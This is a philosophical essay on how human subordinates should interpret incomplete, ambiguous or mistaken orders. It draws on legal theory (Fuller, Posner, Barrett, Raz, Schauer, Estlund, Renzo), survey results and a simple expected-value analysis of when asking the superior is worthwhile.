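Judge Foster wants to acquit. He points out that the courts have long excused killing in self-defence, although nothing in the statute's wording allows it. He argues that they do so because criminal law exists to deter people, and no threat of punishment will deter a man who is fighting for his life. He thinks the same is true of starving men in a cave. To show that he is being faithful to the legislature, he compares himself to a servant. Even a very dim housemaid, he says, would realise that an order to "peel the soup and skim the potatoes" isn't what her mistress meant. And if her master shouts "drop everything and come running" while she is pulling the baby out of the rain barrel, she understands that he never thought of such a situation.

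The first of these orders has two words in the wrong places by mistake. In the second, the master said exactly what he meant, but the housemaid still shouldn't obey it.

Judge Tatting, one of two judges who attack Foster's reasoning, objects that criminal law has several purposes besides deterrence, including retribution and rehabilitation, and asks which of them should control the exception. He also asks whether it would cover the explorers if Whetmore had refused to take part from the beginning, or if they had simply chosen him as the weakest. The court had once convicted a starving man of stealing a loaf of bread, and Tatting doesn't see how hunger can excuse killing a man if it doesn't excuse stealing bread. He is so torn that he withdraws from the case.

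Judge Keen objects that judges who want to rewrite a statute first imagine that it has a single purpose, then find that "a mythical being called 'the legislator'" left a gap in it, and fill the gap to suit themselves. He doubts that the murder statute has a purpose in any ordinary sense. If it does, he says, that purpose might hurt Foster's case, since earlier generations may have made the ban so sweeping because they were tempted to cannibalism themselves.

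Tatting's point about multiple purposes hardly applies to the housemaid. Her master may want help with a fire or only his slippers, but she doesn't need to know which, because almost nothing he could want would make him prefer that she let the baby drown. The only exception that comes to mind is an even worse emergency in the house.

His question about how far an exception reaches is more serious. If the baby is a good enough reason to be late, what about a pan of milk that is about to boil over? The housemaid has an easier task than a judge, because she only has to decide what to do now and doesn't have to announce a rule for everyone else. But Keen's remark about sweeping language applies to her too, although emphatic words can rule out the smaller exceptions to an order and still leave the largest open. A master whose servants always have some excuse for being late may say "drop everything"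 precisely because he is tired of hearing about the milk. In that case he has decided that the milk is no excuse, but he still hasn't decided whether the baby is one.

The housemaid example shows that an order can have exceptions nobody stated, and everyone knows what the master would say about the baby. But Foster still needs evidence that the murder statute has the exception he wants, because nobody knows what its drafters would have said about men who throw dice to decide whom to eat.

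### A message that stops at "Go"

The American judge Richard Posner (1986), in *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution*, looked to the army for a model of interpretation. In his example, the lieutenant commanding the lead platoon in an attack meets an unexpected enemy pillbox. He radios his company commander to ask whether to attack it head-on or go round it to the left. The commander answers "Go—", but static drowns out the rest, and the lieutenant can't reach him again.

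Posner says it would be irresponsible for the subordinate to wait until the radio works. The part of the message he heard shows that the commander wanted him to get past the pillbox, and the commander would surely rather have him choose the route himself than let the attack fail. Posner thinks judges are in the same position when a statute is unclear and they can't ask the legislature what it meant. They should ask what the legislators would have wanted them to do now that communications have failed.

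However, "Go" could also have been the start of "Go back". The attack already under way makes the commander's wishes fairly clear, and the fragment adds little. The reconstruction also doesn't settle whether the lieutenant should attack the pillbox or bypass it, which was his question. Posner anticipates the worry that the lieutenant will then do whatever he personally thinks best, and answers that he is also subject to the army's doctrine and can't make up his own. The lieutenant should imagine how the commander would have acted with both men's knowledge, so that he contributes information but the commander's preferences determine the decision. That seems a good description of faithful performance, meaning what a subordinate who respects his superior's authority would do in the actual circumstances.

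The example's implications are less clear for someone like the guard at the gates, whose order arrived complete. Posner says that judges must obey clear orders. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least thirty-five, and some scholars had suggested, to make a point about interpretation, that the framers might have been content with anyone who was equally mature. Posner thinks the provision is clear because American lawyers know that legislators often set a fixed age to avoid arguments about who is mature. Superiors give orders like this as well. A commander who forbids fires after dark may know that the enemy could not see some of them, and may still prefer a simple ban to letting each soldier judge which fires are safe. If he does, reading in an exception for safe fires defeats the order, even when the fire really is safe.

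Posner also discusses a problem he calls "intention about intention". Some American states selected jurors from eligible voters at a time when women could not vote. When women got the vote, courts had to decide whether they could also serve on juries. The legislators had certainly not intended to put women on juries, but they may not have intended to keep them off if the voting laws changed. A Pennsylvania court held in 1921 that women had become eligible, but courts in Illinois and Massachusetts later held that they had not. Posner favours eligibility but calls the argument for it no more than plausible.

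Any attempt to say what an absent superior "would have wanted" has to settle whether she wants her order to stay tied to what she knew when she gave it or wants the subordinate to use what he has learned since. An employer who leaves someone in charge of her household for months probably wants him to use what he learns, but Crassus did not want that from his subordinate.

### When there is no single commander

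Textualists hold that judges should follow what a statute's words mean to an ordinary reader, not what its makers were trying to achieve. They reply to Posner that his story has a single commander, while a legislature has hundreds of members who may vote for the same text for opposite reasons. The text is often a compromise in which one side gets its law and the other gets limits on it. A judge who extends such a law to serve its "purpose" gives one side something it failed to win.

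Posner's example is the Death on the High Seas Act, which let families sue over deaths on the high seas. In 1970 the Supreme Court relied partly on that law when it allowed a suit over the death of a dock worker in Florida's coastal waters. Posner complains that the Court in effect deleted the word "High" from the Act. He adds that this makes such laws harder to pass, because legislators can't defend a bill by pointing to its limits if courts are going to ignore them.

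He does not think this defeats the comparison with the army. He says that institutions have purposes even when their members have different motives, and that soldiers also serve under superiors whose goals they may not share. He rejects the proposal of Frank Easterbrook, a fellow judge, to apply a statute only where it expressly covers the matter or leaves it to the courts to develop the law, because laws would then go out of date within a few years. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem of compromise. Suppose two commanders had disagreed about the attack and settled on "Go as far as the pillbox". A lieutenant who went round the pillbox to serve the attack's larger purpose would be taking sides between them.

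Most orders from one person have no such history. The absent employer didn't bargain with anyone over the words "soup meat", and she has preferences that her housekeeper can learn. The textualist's point about compromise therefore mostly doesn't apply to these orders. It does apply when an order that seems to come from one person was really a compromise. If one parent wanted the children to watch no television, the other wanted two hours, and they agreed on one, a babysitter who allows an extra half hour upsets that agreement, even if she has a good reason.

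In *Faithful Interpretation*, the legal scholar Philip Frickey (1995) thinks a faithful domestic employee may have much more freedom than a faithful judge or police officer. An employer who entrusts her children to someone for a long time has in effect told him to act appropriately in the circumstances, unless she has also given him absolutely clear limits. Lawmakers have to tell the whole public what its duties are, and countless officials apply what they write, so Frickey doubts a legal system could work with that much flexibility. He doesn't attribute the difference to the wording of the instructions. If he is right, it matters how many people rely on the words as well as how many wrote them. A safety order on a factory noticeboard may have a single author, but everyone who works near the machines needs to know what the others will do.

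Another textualist argument applies to orders almost unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* notes that Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist on the Supreme Court, often argued that any other method leaves judges freer to follow their own preferences. Judges have appealed to the "spirit" of the law for terrible ends, and a housekeeper can just as easily persuade himself that his employer would have wanted whatever he wants. But he has a living superior who can correct him, if he is willing to listen. Frickey passes on a joke in which Moses doesn't listen. God tells him that people must not cook a calf in its mother's milk, and Moses takes this to mean that they need separate dishes for milk and meat. God repeats the words, and Moses takes them to mean that people must wait six hours between eating meat and drinking milk. After a few more rounds, God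 gives up and tells him to have it his way.

### The babysitter's weekend

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the Biden administration's plan to cancel student loans. The Court relied partly on the "major questions doctrine", which requires a government agency to show clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Critics had said that textualist judges were abandoning the text by using it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied that the doctrine only reflects how people ordinarily understand instructions.

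Barrett's main example is a parent who leaves her children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. In a passage quoted at length by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Barrett allows that the trip may literally fit the instruction but finds it "highly doubtful" that it fits a reasonable understanding of it. Such words would normally cover a trip to an ice cream parlour or a cinema. Barrett also imagines a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock and sends a clerk to the orchard for more. The clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, and KRDO quotes Barrett as saying that a clerk who "stretches the words to their fullest" would soon be out of a job.

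Barrett's unstated limit gives the babysitter less freedom than the words of her instruction do, whereas the guard at the gates needs an exception that gives him more. Aquinas's advice to keep to the letter when in doubt therefore doesn't help her, because the letter permits nearly anything. She would do better to choose something that both the words and any likely intention would cover, such as ice cream, or she could telephone the parent.

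A post on the law blog Notice & Comment says Barrett's argument rests on the empirical claim that people don't empower others to do high-stakes things without saying so clearly. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested her example on 475 Americans. In their version the parent says, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant read one of five endings, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was.

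| What the babysitter does | Said it violated the instruction | Average rating for reasonableness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Buys pizza and ice cream and rents a film to watch together | 0% | 6.84 |
| Plays card games with the children and buys nothing | 49% | 5.83 |
| Takes them to the amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rents a film that only he watches | 85% or 89% (the paper gives both) | 3.32 |
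| Hires an entertainer who brings a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

Only 8% of participants thought that the babysitter's trip to the amusement park violated the instruction, and hardly more thought the alligator did. This counts against the claim that people hear a broad instruction as covering only the most reasonable ways of following it. But participants rated the trip more than two points less reasonable than pizza and a film, and the alligator lower still. Most people apparently think that a babysitter can follow an instruction and still do something she should not have done. Tobia and colleagues found that judgments about violation were more closely related to what people took the instruction to mean literally than to its purpose, while ratings of reasonableness were closely related to purpose.

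The result for the card games is the strangest. Half the participants said that the babysitter had violated the instruction, even though he amused the children and saved the parent money. They probably took "Use this credit card" as part of what he had to do. In Barrett's version, the parent only handed over the card and told the babysitter to make sure the children had fun, so the survey's wording may have made spending money look more obedient than it would in that version. Every story also ended by saying that the children had fun, and none included a parent who rang home on Saturday night and got no answer.

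Law professor Josh Blackman's reply to the survey, *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*, suggests that Barrett had in mind people who are familiar with hiring babysitters. That objection is awkward for a textualist, who is supposed to care about ordinary readers rather than the kind of person who gives the instruction. It makes more sense if the question is what a faithful babysitter would do, because she is trying to satisfy a parent. In his subtitle, Blackman asks readers whether they would let a babysitter take their children on such a trip without express authorization. A parent could easily answer no and still agree that the babysitter had not broken the instruction.

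Tobia and colleagues also tested a related theory, that a text becomes less clear when more depends on it. Their participants read about Bob, who needs to deposit a cheque and has either a little or a lot to lose if his bank is closed on Saturday. When he had little to lose, 95% said he knew the bank would be open, compared with 86% when he had a lot to lose. But the stakes made no difference to whether people thought a rule about the bank's opening hours was clear, in any of the four wordings tested. So if a babysitter ought to check before spending a great deal of money, the reason is probably that a mistake would waste more money and a phone call would still take almost no effort, rather than that high stakes make her instructions harder to understand.

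Barrett's reasoning came up again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the US Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports does not allow him to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted her *Nebraska* opinion for the point that a reasonable interpreter would not expect Congress to hand such a large decision to another branch. The line he quoted does not mention the babysitter, and only Barrett and Neil Gorsuch joined this part of his opinion. Elena Kagan and two other justices agreed that the law did not authorize tariffs, but thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough to show it. People who object to the babysitter's trip can differ over their reasons in the same way. Some will say that "make sure the kids have fun" never covered a night in a hotel, while others will say that it might have, but that nobody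 should assume so much without being told.

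## Does accepting authority mean setting one's own judgment aside?

A subordinate who reads an exception into an order uses his own judgment. This is in tension with having a superior, who is supposed to decide things so that the subordinate doesn't have to. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory most recent writers on authority either defend or attack, asks in *The Problem of Authority* how anyone could be justified in "subjecting one's will to that of another". He thought that accepting authority does mean setting some of one's own judgments aside, and that doing so can be rational. How a subordinate should respond to an order that doesn't fit the situation depends largely on which judgments he has to set aside.

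### The soldier and the van

Raz's best-known example, from *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), is a soldier named Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to appropriate a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy weighty reasons to disobey. Jeremy accepts that his friend may be right, but says it makes no difference, because it isn't a subordinate's job to decide what is best. He would refuse to commit an atrocity, but he regards this as an ordinary order. Raz claims only that Jeremy understands what accepting authority means, not that he should accept his commander's.

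Raz thinks Jeremy treats the order as an *exclusionary reason*, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. This differs from treating it as a very heavy reason that outweighs whatever his friend can put on the other side. Raz compares the case of Ann, who hears late one evening about an investment she must accept or decline by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgment, so she declines without weighing the offer. Her tiredness doesn't affect whether the investment is good, but it is a reason not to act on her opinion about that.

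On his account, a legitimate authority's order gives a subordinate a reason to do what it says and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the considerations against it. If the tradesman's hardship is one of the excluded considerations, Jeremy's friend can't win the argument by showing that the hardship is worse than Jeremy thought.

Jeremy may still think about the hardship and tell his officer about it. H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, held that a command is supposed to cut off the subordinate's deliberation. Ehrenberg (2013) explains in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption* that Raz asks for less, since he lets the subordinate deliberate about the excluded reasons as long as he does not act on them.

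### Why anyone would accept such an arrangement

Raz's *dependence thesis* is that a legitimate authority must base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. His *normal justification thesis* is that a person usually has good grounds to accept an authority if he will conform better to the reasons that apply to him by following its orders than by relying on his own view of those reasons. Raz later added that deciding the matter correctly must be at least as important as deciding it for oneself. For example, a matchmaker might choose spouses more wisely than most people do without acquiring any authority to choose them.

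Raz thinks it follows that an order replaces some of the subordinate's reasons rather than adding to them. He illustrates this *pre-emptive thesis* with two neighbours who ask an arbitrator to decide where their fence should go. If the loser weighs the ruling against his original arguments and decides the arguments are stronger, there was no point in going to an arbitrator. The winner mistakenly counts his arguments twice if he treats the ruling as a separate reason, because the ruling is based on them.

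On this theory, a superior's authority varies with who receives the order and what it is about. Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, and one could say the same of an engineer who gets a consul's instructions about battering rams.

The theory fits private employment less obviously, since an employer's purpose in giving orders isn't to help her housekeeper act on his own reasons. But once he has agreed to run her household as she would like, he has a reason to follow her wishes, which she usually knows better than he does. He will rarely improve on her orders by trusting his own view of what she wants, though he might by trusting his own view of a factual matter such as cholesterol.

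### Which reasons does an order exclude?

Jeremy's order can't exclude every reason against taking the van, since he would refuse if taking it meant committing an atrocity. According to Raz, an order excludes the reasons against obeying it that the authority was supposed to consider when giving it. The tradesman's loss of income is one of these. But suppose Jeremy reaches the van and finds that its engine seized an hour ago. His officer could not have considered that, so Jeremy can take it into account without overruling the officer.

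The officer may not have considered everything he was supposed to consider. If the engine had seized a month earlier and he should have asked about it, the formula seems to exclude that reason, and Jeremy would have to tow a useless van back to camp. Raz could answer that the officer was deciding whether the army's need for transport justified the tradesman's loss, and never settled whether the army should have a van that couldn't move. That seems right, but it means that Jeremy has to work out what the order was meant to settle before he can tell which reasons it excludes.

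The exclusion applies only to reasons against obeying. Ehrenberg gives the example of a parent who tells a child not to touch the stove because he will get burned, because it will hurt, and because "I'm the mommy". The child can leave the stove alone for any of these reasons, and the parent needn't care which. So a superior can explain an order without making it any less of an order.

Ehrenberg doubts that the law requires people to set aside their reasons against obeying, although he thinks they do so when they accept its authority. An authority can claim obedience without making any claim about how its subjects should reason, just as a person can claim that a glass contains water without claiming that it contains hydrogen. He also points out that some courts let a defendant argue that he broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Those courts treat a reason against obeying as one the defendant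 was entitled to act on.

### Working out what the order is

One attractive way to reconcile obedience with judgment is to say that an order bars a subordinate from acting on his own view of its merits, but not from working out what the order is. A housekeeper can try to work out whether "soup meat" includes chicken without deciding what his employer's children ought to eat. He can consider what she has called soup meat in the past, what she served when she was at home, and what she has written to him since.

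Raz's theory needs a separation like this. He argues that a directive can have authority only if people can identify it without relying on the reasons it was supposed to settle. If an arbitrator told the neighbours to put the fence wherever was fair, they would still have to decide what was fair. Leiter Reports' *Authorities that Perform a "Partial Service"* (2007) raises a puzzle about this condition, which the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg had been discussing with the blog's author. As the title suggests, an authority might settle only some of the reasons. If an employer writes, "Make them something nourishing, but no beef," she has ruled out beef but left her housekeeper to judge what is nourishing. He can't identify everything the order requires without thinking about nutrition, but it still has authority over him on whether to serve beef.

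A more troubling objection is that interpreting an order lets the subordinate reconsider the merits of a question even where the superior tried to settle it. Fuller's housemaid knows that her master's "drop everything" doesn't include the baby she is rescuing, because dropping it would be horrible. If she may reason from what would be good to what her order means, a housekeeper who hates waste may reason that "buy soup meat" couldn't have meant the expensive cut.

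Ehrenberg makes the related point that where a law is vague or conflicts with another, people have to decide what to do by their own reasons, which may be the same ones a clear law would have excluded. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons*, argues more generally that people in institutions often rely on reasons about reasons that do not isolate them from the merits. To use these properly, they need to know something, and often a great deal, about the values behind the decision.

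I think the objection does show that a subordinate can't interpret an order with the merits out of his mind.

Considering the merits of an action when interpreting an order doesn't show that a subordinate is acting on those merits. The housemaid uses the horror of dropping the baby as evidence of what her master wants, not as a reason to overrule him. The difference becomes visible when the superior has unusual tastes. Suppose a housekeeper finds turnips disgusting but knows that his employer loves them. When she asks for vegetables, he buys turnips if he is using the merits only as evidence of what she wants. If he is second-guessing her, he finds some reason why she can't have meant turnips. This test is less useful when he knows little about her, because his guess about what she wants will look very much like his opinion of what she ought to want, and he may not be able to tell which he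 acted on.

### Clear mistakes and great ones

A subordinate may know exactly what an order is and still think it is a mistake. Raz holds that orders generally have to bind even when they are mistaken, because a subordinate who had to check each one before obeying would gain nothing from having a superior. But in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. When someone adds up about thirty numbers, all but one of them whole, a whole-number total is obviously wrong, though it may be off by only a fraction. Another total may be off by thousands, but the only way to find out is to redo the whole sum.

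If subordinates could ignore greatly mistaken orders, they would have to redo their superior's reasoning to identify those orders. They can notice a clear mistake without redoing that reasoning. An authority could therefore still do its job if its clearly mistaken orders were not binding, although Raz declines to say whether they are.

The sum is an easy case because everyone who understands decimals will agree that the total is wrong. Orders can rarely be checked that way. A mistake that is clear to an experienced cook may be invisible to her employer, and an overconfident beginner will think he sees clear mistakes where there are none. The distinction also leaves out how much harm the mistake would do. Someone who half suspects that an order will get people killed seems to have a better reason to reconsider it than someone who half suspects that it will waste flour.

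### Orders that carry more or less weight

Greenawalt and the legal theorist Frederick Schauer treat the force of an order as a matter of degree. On a view like theirs, Jeremy should weigh the order against the tradesman's hardship and expect the order to outweigh it nearly every time. He needs no special rule about atrocities, because the reason against committing one is strong enough to outweigh the order. Different orders can have different weights, as they seem to in ordinary life. For example, an employer's instructions about her child's medicine have more force than her remark about which shop is more pleasant.

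Schauer (1988), who does not oppose strict obedience, argues in *Formalism* that rules work by screening off factors that a sensitive person would otherwise take into account. He describes a Vermont state senator named Hunter, who brought his re-election petition to the county clerk's office at 5:03 p.m., three minutes after the deadline. Hunter said that the office had wrongly told him earlier that day that he had to come in person. The clerk, Jane Norman, refused the petition and said, "I have no intention of breaking the law, not for Jesus Christ himself." The three minutes could hardly have mattered to the election, but a deadline would have little force if officials waived it whenever lateness was harmless. Schauer uses the case to show that an official may have a choice about whether to apply even a clear rule, and may deny having made that choice. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991),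 he defends treating a rule as a strong presumption, which gives way only when the reasons against it are especially pressing.

Raz would object that this counts some reasons twice. If the officer has already compared the tradesman's hardship with the army's need for transport, and Jeremy compares them again with the order added to one side, he counts the army's need once by itself and again as part of the order. But an order can have weight of its own. Other soldiers may be making plans that depend on the van, Jeremy may have promised to obey, and his officer will find it harder to rely on him if he doesn't. None of these reasons existed before the officer spoke, so Jeremy can add them without double counting. It is harder to explain in terms of weight why Jeremy thought the decision wasn't his to make.

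In *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority*, Fives describes a "pluralist" view that people can have a duty to obey the law without deferring to anyone's judgment. Fives agrees with the pluralists that legitimacy can have several grounds, but rejects their objections to authority.

### The gap

Schauer and another legal theorist, Larry Alexander, noticed that a superior can be wise to demand strict obedience even when a subordinate would be wise to deviate. Alexander called this "the gap" in a 1991 article of that name.

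Suppose that in one season the players on Greenawalt's basketball team spot twenty "certain" baskets while they are supposed to be running out the clock, and that taking the shot would help the team in eight of these cases and hurt it just as much in each of the other twelve. The coach does better to ban all such shots, because the ban prevents twelve bad results and gives up eight good ones. But suppose Cheryl spotted five of the twenty and was right about every one. The team would do better each time if she ignored the ban and took the shot.

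The coach can't close the gap by telling her players to shoot only when they are right, since they always think they are. If she makes an exception for Cheryl, the others may decide that they are as good as Cheryl. She may have reason to punish Cheryl even for a shot that helped the team, because the ban will stop working if the players learn that success excuses breaking it. Some of the severity of commanders like Crassus makes sense for the same reason, however unfair it was to the person beaten.

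But a player who is no better than average has the same reason to hold the ball as the coach has to ban the shot, since players like her are right only two times in five when they feel certain. A player does well to shoot anyway only if she has good evidence that she is more reliable than the others, or that this case is unlike the ones where people go wrong. Feeling certain doesn't count as such evidence, because the players who were wrong felt certain too.

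Raz might say that a subordinate who does better overall by treating a superior's orders as binding should treat all of them that way. The gap is a problem for this reply, because a policy that is best overall can still be wrong in a case where the subordinate knows better. Ehrenberg notes that Alexander, in an earlier article, denied that the law provides exclusionary reasons but left open the possibility that people should treat it as though it did.

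### How much trust has the subordinate been given?

Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher who thinks of laws as a kind of plan, argues in *Legality* (2011) that people make plans partly to settle whom to trust with what. Planners who trust the competence and character of the people carrying out a plan can leave them a good deal of discretion, while planners who don't will write detailed rules and expect people to keep to the wording. Someone interpreting the rules should first ask how much competence and good character each method of interpretation demands, and how much the planners thought he had. He should then choose the method that best serves the planners' aims without demanding more than that.

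On Shapiro's account, an interpreter who thinks the planners underestimated him still can't give himself more discretion, since that would reopen a question the plan was supposed to settle. So the engineer at Leucae had only the discretion that Crassus's trust in him allowed, though he may have deserved far more trust. If Cheryl's coach has told her often enough to use her head, the trust she has been given is much closer to the trust she deserves.

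A subordinate can find it hard to tell how much a superior trusts him, though. An employer may write three pages of instructions because she thinks her housekeeper is a fool, or because she will be at sea for a month and wants to save him trouble. She may trust him completely with her children but not with her money. Shapiro's account works best in an institution with a long record of giving some people discretion and denying it to others. A housekeeper in his first week has very little evidence of how much his employer trusts him.

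### When the authority makes an honest mistake

A recent debate about soldiers in unjust wars bears on how bad or how obvious a superior's mistake must be before a subordinate may act on his own view of it. The orders in this debate are unjust rather than ill-suited to the situation, but the authority has made its mistake in good faith.

Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), begins with a jailer who has watched a trial and knows that the jury convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best. The jailer could look the other way while the prisoner escapes, but Estlund thinks he should keep him locked up, after contesting the mistake in whatever ways he can. In another version, the prisoner is guilty of embezzling $1,000, but he is sentenced to twenty years when anything over five would be indefensible. Estlund thinks the jailer should carry out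 that sentence too.

The jailer's duty depends on the procedure that produced the order. Estlund imagines citizens voting on whom they would like to see in prison, with no attempt to find out who is guilty. A jailer who received prisoners this way could not claim that someone else had considered their guilt. Estlund's *honest mistake standard* requires the authority to have used a procedure that makes a real and competent effort to get the answer right. He argues that soldiers can have a duty to fight in an unjust war if their government meets this standard when it decides to fight.

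Estlund also limits how wrong the order can be. An authority has a "range of error", and its order loses its force if the order is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts as the authority states them, or if the authority's view of the facts is not even close to reasonable. Soldiers might have to obey an order to give prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three, but not an order to torture them. This limit depends on the size of the mistake, which Raz thought subordinates generally couldn't judge without redoing the authority's reasoning. Estlund can answer that a subordinate doesn't have to redo all of that reasoning to see that torture is far from just.

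In *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025), Massimo Renzo puts the limit closer to Raz's clear mistakes. He argues that an order creates only a presumption that the subordinate should exclude contrary reasons. The subordinate may weigh those reasons if he is justified in believing that the authority is mistaken and is sufficiently confident of it. Otherwise he has to obey, even if the order is wrong. He needn't examine every order, but he should look harder when a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. Renzo applies this to a driver at a red light on a deserted road at night, who can see that nobody is coming. Raz accepted that the driver ought to stop. Renzo thinks the driver easily meets the conditions for weighing contrary reasons and may sometimes drive on, although stopping is still the default.

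Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, defends much of this view but objects that confidence can't be all that matters. He argues that a soldier shouldn't have to obey an order that would help bring about the collapse of civilization just because he is slightly less confident than the threshold requires. Renzo replies that soldiers can't test every order for disasters without losing the benefit of having an authority. And if suspecting a disaster were enough to release soldiers from an order, they might also refuse to fight a war necessary to save civilization.

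That is a good reply to the proposal that mere suspicion should cancel an order, but it doesn't show that a subordinate needs the same degree of confidence before refusing, whatever is at stake. Renzo already wants him to investigate more carefully when a mistake would be worse, and it would be natural to let the confidence he needs depend on the likely harm from wrongly obeying and from wrongly refusing. He can require strong evidence before refusing an order that would waste some flour, if refusing would upset the household, but he shouldn't wait until he is nearly certain when obeying might kill someone and refusing would cause a ten-minute delay.

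Venezia (2020), in *Mistaken authority and obligation*, rejects the idea that good faith alone gives an order to do something wrong any binding force. On this view, an order creates an obligation if the authority is permitted to give it, because the authority is then acting within its jurisdiction, and good faith can't create an obligation outside that jurisdiction. Whether an honestly mistaken order binds therefore depends on whether "permitted" refers to the facts or to what the authority could reasonably have known, since the two differ in such cases.

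Renzo answers with an example about a promise. You promise to turn on a neighbour's irrigation system while he is away, but as you reach for the switch you realise that flipping it will electrocute Mrs. Clarke next door. Renzo says that the promise did bind you, but that your duty not to kill her overrides it. The promise would not have bound you if you had known about the danger when you made it. But if promises made in ignorance also failed to bind whenever keeping them would be seriously wrong, nobody could rely on a promise to flip a switch without first checking the wiring.

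Everyone in this argument agrees that you should leave the switch alone, but they may disagree about what you should do next. You could go home if the promise never bound you, but if it still has some force, you ought to tell your neighbour what happened and perhaps water the garden with a can. Similarly, if a mistaken order keeps some of its force, a subordinate who departs from it should stay as close to it as he safely can and report what he has done.

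Estlund suggests one possible reason why a confident subordinate might sometimes be free to disobey. Perhaps he may act on a consideration only if he has reason to believe the authority never took it into account, and only if the authority would have had no justification or excuse for its decision had it done so. Jeremy could apply this test to the van. If the engine has seized and his officer doesn't know, the officer could hardly defend the order once he found out. But if the officer knew the tradesman needed the van for his living and decided to take it anyway, Jeremy's friend has told him nothing the officer hadn't already considered.

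## What if the superior has a reason that was not given?

Jeremy often can't tell what his officer took into account, because officers give many orders without explaining them. Suppose a patrol has orders to avoid contact with the enemy and not to capture anyone. It comes across the enemy general, unguarded. Seizing him could wreck ongoing peace talks that the patrol's commander has not mentioned.

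To the patrol, nearly everything favours capture. The commander probably never imagined finding the general alone, so he seems not to have decided whether to capture him in that case. Gellius's more permissive camp would probably have told the men to go ahead, since the men can see no harm in it. If they ask Aristotle's question, what the commander would have said had he been present, they will answer that he would have told them to capture the general. They would be wrong, because they can only imagine a commander who knows what they know. Posner wanted his lieutenant to combine his own knowledge with his superior's, but a subordinate can't do that with facts he has never heard.

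### Why superiors keep their reasons back

The commander in the example has to keep the talks secret because the enemy may capture and question his men, and a rumour might end the negotiations. Other superiors are in a hurry, like a coach with twenty-four seconds left on the clock. A commander may also give a dozen patrols the same bare order so that each can predict what the others will do, which is harder if each has a rationale to apply in its own way. And some superiors don't want an argument, and a reason gives the subordinate something to disagree with, as it did for Crassus's engineer once he knew what the mast was for.

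Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, writes in *The Second Relectio*, on the law of war, that it would be neither possible nor wise for rulers to explain every government decision to all the common people.

Knowing why a superior gave no reason for an order would help the subordinate interpret it. A commander who is guarding a secret knows something important that the subordinate doesn't. One who was in a hurry may have overlooked something and be glad to hear of it, and one who dislikes arguments may have no good reason. A superior's silence is therefore weak evidence that he has a good reason. The wording of the order can be better evidence, if he doesn't word all his orders the same way.

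### Working out the patrol's choice

Suppose that capturing the general scores 10 points if there is no hidden reason against it and loses 90 if there is, while leaving him alone scores 0. These numbers, like those below for the patrol, are only illustrative. If *p* is the chance of a hidden reason, capturing him scores 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p* on average. This is better than leaving him alone only if *p* is below 10%.

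The men start by putting the chance of a hidden reason at 5%, which makes capture worth 5 points on average. But they have not yet considered how categorical their order was. Suppose commanders give an order like this 90% of the time when they have a hidden reason and 30% of the time when they don't. Out of 1,000 patrols, 50 have a commander with a hidden reason, and 45 of those receive the categorical order. So do 285 of the other 950. There is therefore a hidden reason for 45 of the 330 patrols that receive the order, or about 13.6%. At that chance, capture loses 3.6 points on average, so the patrol should obey.

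It should obey even though the odds are better than six to one that capturing the general would do no harm. The calculation also does not depend on the order having any authority of its own, so a soldier who felt no duty to obey and cared only about the outcome for his side would still have to leave the general alone.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the men begin at 3%, the order raises the chance of a hidden reason to only 8.5%, and capture is the better choice. But the patrol can't tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance. The 90% and 30% are also guesses about another person's mind, which people often misjudge. The size of the possible loss matters too. If capturing the general against a hidden reason would lose 300 points instead of 90, the patrol should leave him alone whenever the chance of such a reason is above about 3.2%.

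A hidden reason should count only so far as something makes it likely, such as the wording of the order, the superior's habits or the kind of work they are doing. Peace talks are a real possibility in a war, but few employers have a secret reason for where their housekeeper buys soup. If an imagined reason were enough, a nervous subordinate could never depart from any order, because he can always think of a secret that would forbid it. A housekeeper whose employer insisted on Store X could imagine a desperate reason to keep going there after the store was destroyed, but he could just as easily imagine one for going elsewhere.

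Suppose a commander makes his orders sound absolute 90% of the time, whether or not he has a hidden reason. The patrol then learns nothing from his wording, so the chance that he has a hidden reason stays at 5%, and the men take the general. A superior who wants subordinates to respect reasons he can't give them should save his most emphatic language for the orders that need it.

### What asking is worth

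If the patrol can ask its commander first, and he knows about the talks, it can capture the general when there is no hidden reason and leave him when there is one. That scores 10 points in 86.4% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 8.6. Without asking, the best the patrol can do is 0, so a free and reliable answer is worth 8.6 points. The same calculation works for other estimates:

| Chance of a hidden reason | Capture at once | Leave him alone | Ask, then do what the answer warrants | What asking adds to the best choice without it |
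|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 13.6% | −3.6 | 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Asking adds most when the chance of a hidden reason is 10%, where the patrol has no reason to prefer either choice. At 5%, the men would capture the general if they had to choose at once, but asking still nearly doubles their expected payoff. Asking adds little when they are nearly certain there is no hidden reason.

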